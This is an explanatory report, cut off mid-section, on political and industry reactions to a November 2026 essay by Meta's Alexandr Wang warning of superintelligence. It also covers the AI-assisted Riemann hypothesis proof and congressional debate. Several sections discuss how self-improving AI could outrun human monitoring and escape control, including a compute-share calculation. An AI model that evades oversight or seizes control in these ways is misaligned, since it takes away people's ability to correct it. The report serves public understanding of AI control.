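# Political and industry reactions to Alexandr Wang's November 2026 superintelligence warning

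## Wang's essay and the week in which it appeared

On Sunday 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on X titled "Superintelligence is Arriving". Wang wrote that AI models would soon be able to do all of the research that improves AI, that it was hard to see how humanity could keep control of that process if nothing constrained it, and that people's choices over the next year would strongly affect what came after. Meta is one of the frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable AI models. Within a day, a member of Congress, a former presidential candidate and commentators from the left and right had responded, some of them demanding a stop to the work that Wang leads.

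Wang is 29 and made his name with Scale AI, which he co-founded to label training data for AI models. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put Wang at the centre of the company's AI effort as head of Meta Superintelligence Labs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, Fortune). Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, largely for AI infrastructure, and has raised the bottom of that range at every quarterly report since January.

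Superintelligence, sometimes called artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI that exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. According to The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026), Wang had in mind fields such as scientific research, problem-solving and technological development. A program that beats everyone at chess alone, or even at mathematics alone, does not qualify.

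Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Lin (2026), in *Intelligence as Infrastructure*, defines it more briefly as AI that designs better versions of itself. Research at a lab consists of having ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. Once models can do all of that, each generation can work on the next without waiting for people, and the speed of human thinking no longer limits progress. The definition doesn't specify how fast the systems would improve. If the experiments need scarce chips or weeks of running time, improvement could be quite slow even with no people involved.

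### The proof that set it off

Wang was reacting to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released two days earlier, on 20 November. Alpöge had found the proof together with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is the infinite sum 1/1^*s* + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … for numbers *s* greater than 1. Mathematicians extend this function to the complex numbers. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers, and these zeros are well understood. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the other zeros have real part ½. The positions of these other zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. If the conjecture holds, the number of primes up to *x* differs from the standard estimate by at most a constant times √*x* ·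 log *x*, so the primes are about as regular as they could be.

Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean rather than a conventional paper, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Lean is a programming language that states mathematical arguments precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, adds that the work came from a model Anthropic had not released, and that the AI's explanation of the proof runs past 250,000 pages. That is too long for anyone to read in a weekend, so confidence in the result rests on the computer check.

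Checking the proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of 21 November, certifies the proof as correct and gives the grounds. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as already stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different languages, then accepted the export. Two of these checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument, assuming ordinary set theory.

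So the Riemann hypothesis was a theorem by the time Wang wrote about it, but some of the coverage was out of date. In the Newsweek article *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, Giella (2026) still described the work as unchecked on 23 November, which made the warning look more speculative than it was.

It is harder to say how much of the proof was Claude's work. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's announcement at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A specialist was clearly involved, at least at the start. Alpöge chose the line of attack, which combined two ideas from a simplified setting, and steered the work to the full-size problem that matched it. After that, by his own account, Claude "far outpaced me". His timeline covers about six weeks, from an OpenAI result of 6 October to 16 November.

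Few people had expected the proof so soon. Williams notes that Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasts on the site Metaculus put the date in the 2040s as late as July and around 2035 just before the announcement, although Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters there do not keep their predictions up to date. Yet OpenAI's models had already settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May and the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and in October the company released more than 700 results at once.

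The hypothesis had already featured in arguments about dangerous AI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove it and converts the solar system into computing machinery to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, wrote on the day of the announcement that this was the one mathematical result people had named beforehand as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He had a good reason for treating it differently from the earlier successes. A sceptic could say that AI had solved whichever famous problems happened to suit it, but that objection is much weaker for a problem people chose in advance. Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is too low for a bomb, though the company might go on to enrich it further.

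### From a theorem to a loss of control

Wang starts from the same event. Lichtenberg quotes him calling Claude an "alien mind that we don't understand" and the building of an atomic bomb "a homework problem" next to the Riemann hypothesis. Wang infers that if AI can do that, it already has the intelligence for superhuman performance in other fields and lacks only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", where "plumbing" means technical infrastructure. The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026) mentions further evidence, the progress of the past two years in coding, cyber capabilities and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

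Wang expects models to become clever enough to automate all AI research and, as The Express Tribune quotes him, "clearly superhuman" at improving themselves. They would also speed up work in biology, weapons and economics faster than people could keep up with. Kanchwala (2026), in the Free Press Journal article *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, reports the point as a concern that research might run faster than humans can understand or monitor. Supervisors who cannot follow the research can still switch it off, but they will have trouble knowing when to do so.

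Wang then draws the conclusion that made the headlines, which contains two claims. He finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He finds it equally hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", a sentence that Giella quotes and most other reports leave out. The first claim is only about unconstrained self-improvement, so someone who accepts it can still argue that labs should constrain the process, for example by requiring human sign-off between generations of models or capping the computing power they put into it. The second claim is about the finished system, however it is built. If it is right, building that system carefully leads to the same loss of control as building it recklessly.

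Wang does not conclude that the outcome is fixed. He criticizes what he calls "lazy thinking" in the AI industry, the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only open problem is making it safe. He also rejects a "handover", his word for letting AI systems take over running society from people. He wants technology to give everyone more agency, which he says would take "meaningfully different" actions from the industry's "default path". He considers this urgent because he expects the next year to strongly influence the result.

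The weakest step in the argument is the one from a single theorem to every other field. Williams raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence that solves the Riemann hypothesis does not extend far beyond abstract domains like mathematics and coding. Models could then solve the hardest problems in number theory but struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check with certainty whether an answer is right, which is rarely possible in law, politics or management.

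But Wang's worry about control could still be justified without the sweeping version of the claim. Yudkowsky claims only that the methods should carry over to anything one can definitely test, and adds that "make AI better at making AI" falls into that category. A model that is superhuman at testable things and mediocre at the rest would not be a superintelligence by the usual definition, but it might still automate the research that produces better AI. Whether it could depends on how much of AI research is testable and how much is limited by something other than intelligence. Wang's own list of obstacles weakens his case a little because it includes experimentation, and many AI experiments take chips and time however clever the designer is. Williams thinks the proof could foreshadow faster progress in the coming months but says that nobody knows for sure, which seems fair.

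### What Wang did not ask for

In press accounts of the essay, Wang addresses his requests to the industry in general and proposes no halt to development, no law and no limit on what labs may build. The New Indian Express reports that he asks the industry to put safety, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and security alongside technological progress, and to change from the default path. Kanchwala reports that he urges companies to go beyond safety and security and build things that strengthen human agency. The two reports are consistent if Wang considers safety necessary but far from sufficient.

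This is a very weak restraint. It binds nobody, no event would trigger it, and outsiders have no test for whether a company has left the default path, so each lab, including Meta, would judge its own compliance. It is also hard to reconcile with the second of the two claims about control. If people could not control a system a thousand times more capable than themselves, the straightforward remedy is not to build one, and Wang concedes that this is possible when he denies that superintelligence is inevitable. He does not go on to recommend it, though several of the people who answered him did.

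### The warnings since September

Other AI insiders had given similar warnings in public earlier that autumn. The first came on Tuesday 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic after four months and given up his equity, wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Colleagues still at Anthropic supported him. Solender (2026), in the Axios report *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes one of them, Evan Hubinger: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Another, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could come within the next few years.

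Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action that week. The Republican leaders of both chambers gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent, and many Democrats spoke of it as something to take up in 2027. One senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring extreme predictions to Capitol Hill usually damage their own credibility.

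Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a plan for responsible development in which he warned that models were outpacing their safety measures. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, publicly welcomed one idea, giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

By late November, others had already given warnings, but Wang's differed in its author's position and in its complaint. Coxon had quit, and Hubinger and Marks are researchers, whereas Wang runs the AI effort of one of the biggest spenders in the field and was staying in the job. His company had also been on the other side of the argument. Giella recalls that in August Zuckerberg published an essay calling it "surprising" how full of doom other developers' talk was. The September warnings were about people dying, while the passages of Wang's essay that the press quoted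 are about people no longer being in charge. That could happen with everyone alive and well. It could also happen with a perfectly obedient AI if society chose to hand things over to it.

### 20 to 30 November

Much else happened that week, and some reports mixed it up with the reaction to Wang's essay. Each post's ID number on X encodes the time it was posted, so the order of posts there is easy to establish. Wang's essay went up at 22:50 UTC on 22 November (5:50 p.m. in New York). Giella's list of reactions opens with a post by Elon Musk about SpaceX's future use of superintelligence, but Musk posted it almost two hours before Wang posted his essay.

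OpenAI's proposal is the more important case. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests that labs compare their models by a shared statistical measure, as groundwork for common safety standards. The piece carries the same date as Wang's essay, and OpenAI's page gives no hour, so the page doesn't show which came first. Still, the piece is very unlikely to be a reply to Wang. OpenAI would have had to write and clear it in the nine hours left of that Sunday in California, and Pachocki says that the decision to publish internal measurements "took some consideration". He also links to the essay he is building on, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published on 30 November, responds to Pachocki's proposal.

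*AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by 3 December many people had said they opposed handing the future to AI, and OpenAI had published a post on the subject. Wang's essay may well have helped to start that discussion, but the shared word "handover" alone does not prove it.

| Date (times in UTC) | Event | Relation to Wang's essay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge releases the proof of the Riemann hypothesis; Yudkowsky calls it a warning sign (18:20) | Earlier; the proof is the essay's trigger |
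| 21 November | The Lean and Mathlib communities certify the proof | Earlier |
| 22 November, hour not stated | Pachocki proposes a shared measure of model progress | Coincidence |
| 22 November, 20:59 | Musk posts about SpaceX and superintelligence | Coincidence, although Giella lists it as a reaction |
| 22 November, 22:50 | Wang publishes "Superintelligence is Arriving" | The essay itself |
| 22–23 November | Jon Favreau, once Barack Obama's chief speechwriter, urges elected officials to stop the labs; Wang answers him at 04:21 on the 23rd | Response |
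| 22–23 November | Representative Yassamin Ansari, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, and the commentators Megyn Kelly and Jemele Hill comment | Response |
| 23 November | Jensen Huang returns to the chipmaker Nvidia after resigning, during a turbulent spell for AI shares | Coincidence |
| 24–25 November | Williams and Mowshowitz publish analyses of the Riemann proof | Coincidence; both respond to the proof |
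| 30 November | Mowshowitz comments on OpenAI's proposal | Coincidence; a response to Pachocki |

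## Public reactions, Wang's reply and Meta's own conduct

Wang's essay, about 800 words long, spread fast. Lichtenberg cites The Next Web, a technology site, which counted more than 8 million views in the first half day. GenK's *Siêu trí tuệ đang tới* (2026), a Vietnamese feature, gives about 7.7 million views after a day, with 31,000 likes and more than 5,000 reposts. The two view counts can't both be exact, because a view count only goes up, but they are close. A view on X indicates little beyond the post appearing on someone's screen. By GenK's figures, the post got about one like for every 250 views.

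Jon Favreau, a former Obama speechwriter, called it "f—ing madness" and wanted elected officials to do all they could to keep the labs from "handing over control of humanity to superintelligent machines". The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly listed earlier warnings from Anthropic, a former head of alignment at OpenAI and Elon Musk, and asked how many more it would take to get an "all-hands-on-deck reaction". Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, wrote that AI would take over many fields if everyone followed the path of least resistance, and that the time to change course was now. The journalist Jemele Hill compared the moment to the scene in a disaster film where the crazy scientist warns of a meteor and people go on making grocery lists.

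Lichtenberg presents this as left and right agreeing for once. They did share the alarm, although Kelly is the only conservative commentator whom either Lichtenberg or Giella quotes in reply to Wang. Those who responded agreed less on what to do. Only Favreau and Representative Yassamin Ansari, both Democrats, clearly wanted government to step in. Favreau said what it should prevent but not how, and only Ansari named measures. Kelly wanted a big reaction and Yang wanted a change of course, but neither said who should act. Hill expressed fear, or perhaps exasperation, and asked for nothing.

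Neither article quotes an AI researcher or an employee of another lab responding to Wang. One of the more careful replies to Wang by name was a sceptical one from Christophe Sola, a French online commentator.

### Doubts about the argument

Sola (2026), in *« La superintelligence arrive »*, accepts that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is real and thinks Wang's intuition deserves to be taken seriously. But he denies that all human activities can be ranked on a single scale of intellectual difficulty. If they could, a system that had solved the hardest problem would have little trouble with anything easier, which is roughly how Wang argues from number theory to every other field. Unlike a formal proof, a health policy has to work on actual bodies, through institutions, and among people with different values.

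Sola also points out that nobody has demonstrated an unlimited loop of self-improvement. Labs still need energy, chips, relevant data, money and reproducible experiments. This seems right, but it is more about how fast AI improves than about where it ends up. A limited loop would still cause the trouble Wang describes if it ran for a while after people could no longer follow it.

He also worries about ownership. A machine can outperform people and still depend on whoever holds the servers, data and distribution channels. In that case, most people could lose control to a few companies well before anyone loses control to an AI, a possibility Wang leaves out when he describes "humanity" against the machine.

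A week later, Jim Stewartson, who writes a newsletter about technology and democracy, raised a harsher version of the first doubt. In *Mathocalypse*, Stewartson (2026) calls the recent proofs brute force, with thousands of chatbots trying combinations of existing mathematics until some sequence of steps works. That is hard to believe of the Riemann proof. The number of possible arguments grows exponentially with their length, so blind search would never reach one that takes 17 million lines of code to write down. The system must have some way to identify promising directions. Stewartson also puts "solved" in quotation marks, although the Lean community had certified the proof eight days earlier. His complaint about the industry doesn't depend on any of this. He objects that AI companies treat such discoveries as evidence that humans are obsolete, when they could treat them as a new tool for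 people.

Two better-known sceptics had stated their case before the proof existed. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who used to work at Meta, doesn't believe that scaling up large language models will lead to superintelligence, according to Semafor's January report *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026). In September, the computer scientist Cal Newport went further, stating flatly in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. Both positions are harder to defend now that a language model has done so much of the work on the Riemann proof, but the proof doesn't refute them, since mathematics is only one field. LeCun also called Wang "inexperienced", which may affect how much weight to give Wang's word but not whether the argument works.

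*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), published a few hours before Wang's piece, offers a more useful way to disagree. It splits the usual view into three predictions: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each prediction combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale, so someone can agree with Wang about where AI is heading and still doubt that the next year matters as much as he thinks.

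Two days earlier, the economics writer Noah Smith had questioned the whole framing in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026). He observes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centers on whether self-improvement is near, and he has come to doubt that this is the right discussion to have. His objection does not undermine Wang's second claim, which is about the finished system.

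### Doubts about the motive

When Mark Zuckerberg published a long essay on superintelligence in August, critics had already accused Meta of presenting a sales pitch as philosophy. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, called it "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". Daly uses AI every day and advises companies on adopting it, so the criticism didn't come from hostility to the technology. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* described the essay as a defence against the backlash to AI and to Meta's own practices. The reception leaned towards suspicion, according to The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test*, and some critics said the essay had plenty of utopian language but few specifics.

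The charge could easily be extended to Wang. Meta is spending more than $100 billion this year and needs its investors to believe that the result will be enormous. A warning that the product may escape human control also implies that it will be powerful. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts an earlier warning from Meta's finance chief that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". The company committed much of the money on faith. In the podcast transcript *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Zuckerberg recalls preparing to write a cheque for $100 billion or $200 billion before seeing the models, and asking Wang whether he was sure it would work. Wang's essay also came out in the week that the Nasdaq lost its entire gain for 2026.

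Still, the essay would be an odd advertisement, because the triumph Wang celebrates belongs to Anthropic, a competitor, and he tells readers that superintelligence is not inevitable, which investors in it would not want to hear. Sola says explicitly that the essay isn't publicity from a young company looking for investors. Dan Williams thinks too many well-informed people, including AI pioneers and forecasters with impressive records, take superintelligence seriously for talk of it to be dismissed as the work of charlatans, nice as that would be. Wang can be sincere and good for business at the same time, and nothing in the essay would let a reader distinguish sincerity from promotion.

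Another suspicion is that Meta trails its rivals and would gain if everyone slowed down. It was fair to say that Meta trailed until the summer. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) reported in June that, after a difficult start, a year under Wang had produced Muse Spark, the company's most credible model yet. Whether a trailing company gains from a slowdown depends on the kind of slowdown. Stopping all labs at the same level of capability would let those behind catch up, while slowing them all by the same proportion would keep the last one behind for longer. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, assumed something like the second kind and accused Zuckerberg of resisting a slowdown because it would stop Meta from catching up.

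By November Meta was no longer clearly behind. In September it released Muse, a personal AI assistant that reached the top of the Apple App Store, and in October it released two new models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, reports that Meta's own tests put the new models ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in areas such as coding and memory. Among outside testers, Artificial Analysis saw "a material jump in intelligence" over earlier Meta models, and Vals ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks. A simpler reason to doubt this suspicion is that Wang didn't ask for a slowdown, and his boss had already rejected one.

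### Wang's reply to Favreau

Wang answered Favreau about five and a half hours after posting the essay. He wrote that his warning was not unique, that "this path is not inevitable" and that "leaders and leadership matter more than ever". He said he was proud of the safety work he and Zuckerberg had done, and that Meta was investing more in safety every day and had "rigorous processes" to make each step safe. As examples, he said that Meta had delayed the launch of Muse for months and that Zuckerberg had called on all labs, including Meta, to use the "vast majority" of their computing power for people and customers rather than for recursive self-improvement.

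Favreau had asked elected officials to stop the labs. In the passages that Lichtenberg and Giella quote, Wang doesn't say whether officials should do that. He offers the judgement of company leaders as the safeguard, which is what Favreau was complaining about.

What little support the delay has beyond Wang's word comes from Zuckerberg, who said in September that Meta had held back the Muse agent for several months to make it safe and secure. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes him adding, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." If his account is right, Meta gave up a lot by his own reckoning, since he calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" in the August essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. But outsiders don't know what launch date Meta first planned, or how much of the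 delay went on safety rather than on getting the product to work.

Meta's delay of an assistant protects the people who would have used it but does nothing to slow research inside the company, which had the stronger Muse Wonder ready a month after Muse came out. Wang's essay is about AI taking over that research, which could happen on a lab's own machines with no product on sale. A delayed launch is also a mild case of what Zuckerberg described in August as the most dangerous scenario, leading labs training powerful models and "keeping them for themselves".

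### The compute proposal

Wang's second example comes from the same August essay. Zuckerberg argues there that safety comes from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He applies the same reasoning to hackers, businesses, governments and AI itself. Many agents, each working for a different person, would check one another, and no single superintelligence would rule. He doesn't believe engineers could make one superintelligence that is good for everybody, because people want different things.

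Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment" and called on governments to arrange a pause.

Zuckerberg acknowledges that self-improvement is the hard case for the theory. Any lab that doesn't let its AI direct a substantial amount of computing power towards improving itself "will inherently fall behind", he writes. But a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt, and could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computers. He proposes that Meta and others build so much capacity that they can devote enough to self-improvement "to remain competitive" and still commit the "significant majority" to people's own goals.

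His own number casts doubt on this. Suppose self-improving AI gets a share *f* of all computing power and becomes *k* times as efficient as the systems that serve people. It then has *kf*/(1 − *f*) times as much effective computing power as they do. With *k* = 100, the two sides are equal when *f* is 1/101, or just under 1%. At 10%, the self-improving side has about eleven times as much, although people still direct nine-tenths of the machines. A "significant majority" is therefore nowhere near enough if the gains stay with the system that found them. If labs immediately pass every gain on to customers, both sides are equally efficient, and a 10% share of the machines gives only 10% of the effective computing power. Zuckerberg has some reason to hope for this, since he says that AI innovations get copied within months, but that may be too slow if the system improves quickly.

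The proposal still has some merit. A lab that gives most of its chips to customers has fewer left for experiments and will probably improve its models more slowly. Such a constraint is consistent with Wang's first claim, but it isn't clear that a cap this loose would constrain labs very much.

Meta also gives up little by making this promise. It sells Muse subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month and offers a free version to everyone else, so it needs a great deal of computing power for customers regardless of its views on safety. Zuckerberg writes that most other labs build AI for companies and governments, and argues that the world will be better off if Meta's approach leads. Because Meta has billions of ordinary users, it would benefit from a rule that rewards serving them.

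Zuckerberg's August essay is hard to reconcile with Wang's November warning. In it, Zuckerberg complained about other developers' "doom" and wrote that he couldn't understand why people who believed AI would wipe out most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it. Three months later Wang, his own chief AI officer, found it hard to imagine humanity staying in control but continued to build AI. Zuckerberg also wrote that an AI directing its own goals is "not inherently harmful by itself" as long as people hold the balance of power. His claim that a lab must pursue self-improvement or fall behind sounds a lot like the belief in inevitability that Wang calls lazy thinking, though Wang didn't say whose thinking he meant.

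### Zuckerberg and a coordinated slowdown

Zuckerberg has repeatedly rejected a joint slowdown. In September, after Dario Amodei proposed one and other lab leaders backed the idea, he replied on X that every lab already has the "responsibility and incentive" to go at a safe pace and can act by itself. He added that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. Ten days later, Reuters reported a similar position in a story that ran in The Express Tribune as *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). He said that AI firms could pause over safety concerns and that demand would push them to ensure safety. Forlini reports that he rejected the idea again in an October interview with the Financial Times.

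Forlini thinks this could make the whole plan fail. In game theory, a slowdown is a "weakest link" problem, in which the group does only as well as its least cooperative member. If Meta keeps going, the others have to speed up or let it pass them. This effect is stronger the closer Meta is to the front. Rivals could ignore a company two years behind them, at least for a while, but not one whose models match theirs. Muse Wonder therefore made Zuckerberg's refusal matter more than it had in September.

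Liability is a weak substitute for an agreement here. The prospect of paying damages may well make a company careful about ordinary harms, but after a loss of control over a superintelligence there might be no working court and no company able to pay.

Zuckerberg did write in August that labs should "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if a self-improving AI showed any sign of harmful behaviour. That at least sets a condition for coordinating, but he doesn't say who would decide that it had been met, and a lab would have to notice the behaviour and then tell its competitors about it. His compute proposal needs coordination too. He asks all labs to hold back on self-improvement while arguing that any lab that holds back falls behind. Each lab would therefore want to know that the others were holding back too, as it would in a coordinated slowdown.

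### Checking the promise from outside

Meta's spending is easy to follow because the company reports it to investors. The bottom of its spending range for 2026 has risen by $20 billion since January. The top, $145 billion, is 101% more than it spent in 2025, according to Forlini, which would put last year's figure at around $72 billion. Meta's computing infrastructure has passed five gigawatts. None of this directly contradicts Wang's reply, since Zuckerberg's plan requires a lot of capacity. But the figures show only how much Meta is building, not what it runs there, and the same chips can switch between answering customers' questions and running AI experiments.

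App rankings and subscription numbers give some idea of how many people use Muse, and an analyst could roughly estimate the computing power this takes. Not all of Meta's remaining computing power would go to self-improvement, however. Some would go to ordinary research, advertising systems and training new models. Training is hard to classify. Meta promotes Muse Wonder as good at coding, and that skill makes a model both a better product for customers and more useful for AI research. Meta could therefore count the computing power used to train it as either product development or self-improvement.

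The oversight that Zuckerberg announced in August gives Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. It doesn't cover how the company divides its computing power before a release. Zuckerberg also suggested that labs give the government unfinished versions of new models during training. Officials could then see how capable a model was becoming, but not how much of the research behind it AI had done.

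Altman and Amodei had both favoured giving independent evaluators the access that employees have. An evaluator with that access could check whether Meta was keeping its promise by looking at the records of which jobs ran on which machines. Meta would first have to define self-improvement and state a percentage, since 51% and 95% are both majorities. It would also have to promise an amount of computing power and not only a share, because with a fixed share, each doubling of Meta's total computing power doubles what it can use for self-improvement without breaking its promise.

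## What members of Congress and the White House said

Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, answered Wang more directly than any other member of Congress. She asked how many more engineers and scientists at the leading AI companies "need to warn us about the catastrophic consequences of inaction" before Congress regulates the industry. According to Giella, she wanted Congress to rein in the frontier labs, pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Those measures go well beyond making Meta define its promise about computing power and open the records needed to check it, which a government could also do.

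These demands address different parts of Wang's argument. Rules restricting the labs would address his claim about unconstrained self-improvement, since the labs could continue their work under constraints. A ban would address his claim about the finished system, which he doubts people could control at all. A pause would allow time to work out the rules. Ansari was using Wang's warning to support measures Wang had not asked for or endorsed.

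The demands also predated the essay. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* quotes a post of 4 November, the day after the midterm elections, in which Ansari put the same measures at the top of the Democratic agenda for "day 1". In September she had co-sponsored the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and joined 40 other representatives in urging President Donald Trump to lead international efforts on AI safety and governance. The 41 members made up less than a tenth of the House, and their request was mild compared with a ban, but they sent it to the right person, since members of Congress can't negotiate with China themselves and a president can.

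It is unclear whether Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey was responding to Wang, to the Riemann proof or to neither. Faisal (2026), in *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving*, writes that Booker called on Congress to "rein in the race to recursive self-improvement" on the day of Wang's essay. The article appeared on Paktechstan, a small technology site, and Giella's longer list of reactions doesn't include Booker. Faisal's headline describes "lawmakers" using Wang's warning to push a ban, but Ansari is the only lawmaker the article shows sharing the essay.

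Neither Giella nor Faisal quotes a Republican member of Congress, or anyone at the White House, on Wang's essay. This is only weak evidence that they were silent, since two news articles can't cover everything that 535 members post in a weekend. Silence would fit how Republican leaders behaved in September, though not how every Republican did.

### The September alarm

Jacob Coxon's warning reached Capitol Hill on 8 September, when the House had few working days left before the election. As of 11 September, Solender counted four, to be followed by a six-week recess. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI. Some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson planned a vote that week on a narrow data-centre bill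 and gave no sign of wanting a broader one.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed the leaders of Congress for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The Senate Commerce Committee was also holding bipartisan talks, which OpenAI supported more than other companies did. However, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found little agreement among lawmakers despite the alarm.

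The calendar is a poor excuse on its own, because leaders can keep members in Washington for something they consider an emergency. Johnson didn't consider this an emergency. Many Democrats said they did, but talked about acting in 2027, when they hoped to be in charge. Joe Morelle of New York called AI a top priority for "the next Congress" and said Republicans should be ashamed of having done nothing. Greg Landsman of Ohio said regulating AI was "so straightforward" compared with fixing the national debt, which would take decades.

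In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between Democrats who would compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules, and reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut a bipartisan draft. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a comprehensive proposal this year. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that leaders of both parties showed little interest in it or several other efforts.

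Much of the difficulty concerns state AI laws, which the Trump administration wants federal rules to override. House Republican leaders such as Steve Scalise support broad limits on state regulation. Many Democrats oppose them, as do Republicans who care about states' rights. Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, argued in March that companies could not survive under 50 different frameworks. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a group that promotes marriage and family life, replied in effect that Texas, Florida and Utah had been holding tech companies to account while Congress "fiddled". Because of this dispute, two members who agree completely about superintelligence could still vote differently on a bill.

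### Johnson, Jeffries and China

Johnson argued against a moratorium several times that week. On 13 September he said Congress should resist imposing "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later he said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, with serious consequences for national security, according to NPR. He also thought the labs could restrain themselves, saying, "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down."

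These reasons are hard to reconcile. If a slowdown would give China the lead, it would do so whether Congress ordered it or the labs chose it. Johnson could reply that companies would slow down only as much as they needed to and could speed up again quickly, which would be harder under a law. But a lab that slowed down alone would lose ground to its American rivals well before Chinese competition became a concern.

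The China argument is much stronger against a pause than against other kinds of regulation. A rule that labs must be able to shut a model down, or must let independent inspectors in, would take them some time and money but would not stop their research. Johnson himself said AI must be developed safely. His objection doesn't explain why the House could not vote on milder rules like these, especially since leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic had just supported independent watchdogs.

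Hakeem Jeffries of New York, who leads the House Democrats, said on 14 September that the situation required "decisive congressional action immediately", in line with what leading AI voices were saying about slowing things down. He was less clear about what Congress should do. Solender reported that Jeffries had not decided whether to create a select committee on AI if Democrats won the House, an idea that Senator Ruben Gallego had proposed and Representative Ted Lieu had raised privately. Some members disliked the idea because the new committee might intrude on the jurisdiction of existing ones.

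The issue is less partisan than the disagreement between the two leaders can make it look. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, both called for restrictions on AI, speaking separately at the same Washington event on 15 September. Bannon had made a related demand in May. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) reported that more than 60 people linked to Trump wanted him to require a government review of the most powerful models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed voluntarily to give the government early access for security reviews.

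### Trump's position before the essay

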